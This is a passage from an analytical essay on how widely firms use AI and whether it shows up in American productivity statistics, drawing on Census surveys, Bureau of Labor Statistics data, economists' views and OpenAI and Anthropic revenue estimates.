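Language models may not follow the same curve, since an office can subscribe to a chatbot without moving any machines. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives at typical American firms describe AI use that is widespread but shallow. Most adopters rent AI from outside providers and invest little capital of their own. This should make early losses smaller than in the factories, but it may also limit the gains if they depend on redesigning work.

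The executives report higher productivity, mainly from new products and more demand rather than lower costs, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. One possible reason is that people do not always use the time they save for more work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some of the data are based on the assumption that they do. Early adopters' reasons for using AI also did not consistently match later results in their industries, according to US Bureau of Economic Analysis research reported by TechInformed.

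Losses at some firms can also offset gains at others. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reports an account by Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to explore AI but have not yet seen results. Most have not used AI on a large scale. A third group, perhaps 10% of firms, has learned how to use it and gained a great deal. If that 10% of firms became 10% more productive, 30% became 2% less productive and the rest saw no change, the average gain would be only 0.4%. Apart from the 10% share of firms, these numbers are invented, but they show how large gains at some firms can barely raise a national average.

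None of this evidence measures how much training or custom software adds to the gains from language models. The factory study is the best evidence that reorganisation matters, but it covers an older kind of AI. Its results for older factories also show how reorganisation can go wrong.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". Poleg notes that the Bureau then changed the wording to "in any business function", which includes simple office tasks such as drafting emails.

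The reported share roughly doubled, from about 9% in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026) to about 18% at the end of the year. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that use had grown by 68% in the year before the wording changed. At that rate, the share would have risen from 9% in June to just under 12% by December, so the new wording probably accounts for about 6 of the 18 percentage points.

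The answer also depends on who is surveyed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) uses the same Census survey and finds that the 18% of firms using AI employ 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey that also covers Europe, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked nearly 6,000 senior executives the same questions.

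| Who answered | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, old wording | June 2025 | about 9% |
| American firms, new wording | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| American firms, new wording | Second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% |
| Individual Americans, generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
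| Executives in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |

The share of workers who use AI is higher than the share employed at firms that report using it. Those firms employ only 32% of workers, so even if all their staff used AI, at least 9% of workers must use it at firms that do not report it, unless the surveys reach different kinds of people. These workers may be using AI without their managers' knowledge. People can therefore adopt AI faster than the organisations they work for.

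Many organisations have reasons for not using AI that better models alone would not remove. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that factory managers most often named cost (43%) and the lack of a suitable use (28%) as reasons for not using AI. More productive factories were no more likely to adopt AI, which the researchers take as a sign that a lack of organisational readiness is a key barrier.

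### Three readings of American productivity

American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2% in three months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the fastest growth since 2020. The Bureau had first estimated the annualised rate at 3.6%. Over the whole year, output per hour rose 2.4%, well above the 1.5% average of 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

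Some economists see an effect of AI in these numbers. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, aleximas at first found no sign of AI in the national data but changed this conclusion in March 2026 after a large upward revision. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on productivity still appears small. The researchers did most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the third quarter.

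Investment and the business cycle explain more of the pickup. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) reports that output per hour grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) adds that investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 percentage points of the recent growth, nearly twice as much as before, so they account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point increase. An economist quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) also credits workers who have stayed in the same jobs for longer and become better at them.

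AI also adds to investment, since data centres count as capital and building them creates demand. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data-centre construction has raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the related rise in share prices. Companies that meet higher demand with the same staff record more output per hour, but they could lose that gain when demand falls. Furman also sees small, debatable signs that AI is making the economy more productive. In July he estimated that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, a period in which productivity grew by about 14%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, saw no such effect. He calculated that the same workers and equipment were producing less in early 2026 than before.

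It may be too early to tell. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds that workers have become more productive because they have more and better equipment, but that the economy is not using labour and capital together much more efficiently. The signals were similarly mixed in the early 1990s, before productivity surged. The pandemic also makes comparisons harder. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) considers the rise and fall in measured productivity during those years mostly spurious, partly because the mix of people at work changed.

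A rough calculation shows how long economists might have to wait. If quarterly growth rates vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 3 points, then:

standard error of the average = 3 / √(number of quarters)

Assuming that annualized quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a permanent one-point rise would take 36 quarters, or nine years, to reach twice its standard error. A rise of 0.2 points would take 900 quarters. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that Anthropic expects AI to add 1.0 to 1.2 points a year, while most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3. Economists cannot yet use national productivity figures to distinguish a modest AI effect from none, but they can learn faster by comparing industries and firms.

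### The argument that people set the pace

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effect on the overall economy to be weak at this stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because its spread depends on how fast people change their habits and institutions change their rules. They expect the longest delays where mistakes can seriously hurt people.

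They also think slow diffusion can hold back innovation. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they see progress as a loop in which researchers learn from real-world use. In the AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Recent progress partly supports both views. AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, where developers can create and check problems without waiting for customers, and more slowly on work that needs judgement. If further progress depends on feedback available only from places such as hospitals, courts or construction sites, slow adoption there will also slow AI progress.

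oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. But the adoption surveys broadly support their view of organisations. More than three years after ChatGPT came out, nearly four in five American firms still did not report using AI, even under the broader wording.

### What revenue measures

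AI companies' revenue seems to contradict this picture. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, add up the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, taking each company's recent revenue and extrapolating it to a full year:

| Date | Combined annual revenue | Annual growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
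| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 times |

The last growth rate is annualized from about seven months of data. Growth may also have slowed during 2026, since revenue nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again, though even this slower pace is faster than in 2025. Todd suggested that the acceleration might fade once Anthropic caught up with OpenAI, and adding the two companies' revenues together removes the effect of one taking customers from the other.

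Revenue is better evidence of use than survey answers, because customers have to keep paying. If they pay by the token, they can stop as soon as they find the results useless. But a company may pay for AI to experiment with it, or because its competitors do. An investor's blog post, *But AI companies grow so fast*, warns that start-ups often count trial use as recurring revenue and then lose the customers. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic too if they sell to such start-ups. Accounting differences also distort the two companies' combined revenue. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only its own share of the payment, but Anthropic records all of it. This difference probably inflated the combined growth rate as Anthropic's part grew from $9 billion of a $30 billion total to about $65 billion of $105 billion.

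Revenue has also grown much faster than adoption. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 21% between the start and the second quarter of 2026, while combined revenue more than tripled between January and August. The periods do not match exactly, and revenue includes consumers and other countries, but most of the growth must have come from customers spending more rather than from wider adoption among firms. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to cause this surge. Software companies already had much of what such agents need, including automatic tests and staff who could judge the results. So revenue can grow very fast in fields that have the complements, and Narayanan and Kapoor can still be right about the rest of the economy.

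Revenue of $105 billion is also consistent with weak productivity data. If American customers paid half of it and received value worth twice what they paid, their net gain would be about $50 billion a year, or less than 0.2% of an economy of more than $30 trillion. If revenue and net gains both tripled again, the gain would be about 0.5%, which quarterly fluctuations in the data could still obscure.

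### Why one trend does not predict the other

As with the redesigned factories in David's account of electric power, the gain from AI depends on both how much of the economy's work it does and how much it saves on that work. If AI does 2% of the work and makes it 25% cheaper, the gain is about 0.5%. If developers released models that could do ten times as many tasks, the gain would stay at 0.5% until firms used them for more work or saved more on the work AI already did. If research stopped but firms extended existing AI to 6% of the work, the gain would triple. Weak productivity data therefore cannot show that innovation is slowing, because low adoption would produce the same data.

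Rapid progress in capability does not guarantee that AI will do a larger share of the work or produce larger savings. Models do much better on tests than on real research tasks, so firms may find that a new model helps less than its scores suggest. Some work may also be a poor fit for AI. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, cites economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 argument that AI is unlikely to produce very large gains for the whole economy, given the tasks it is meant to perform. Models have since taken on much longer tasks, which weakens his argument more for programming than for nursing or construction. Even where AI does the work well, cheaper analysis adds little to output if customers do not want more of it or if another step limits how much a firm can produce.

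A later economic boom would not prove that innovation had continued. You and Bye consider a case in which the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion in 2027 and models then stop improving. They still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry, because customers would keep finding uses for existing models.
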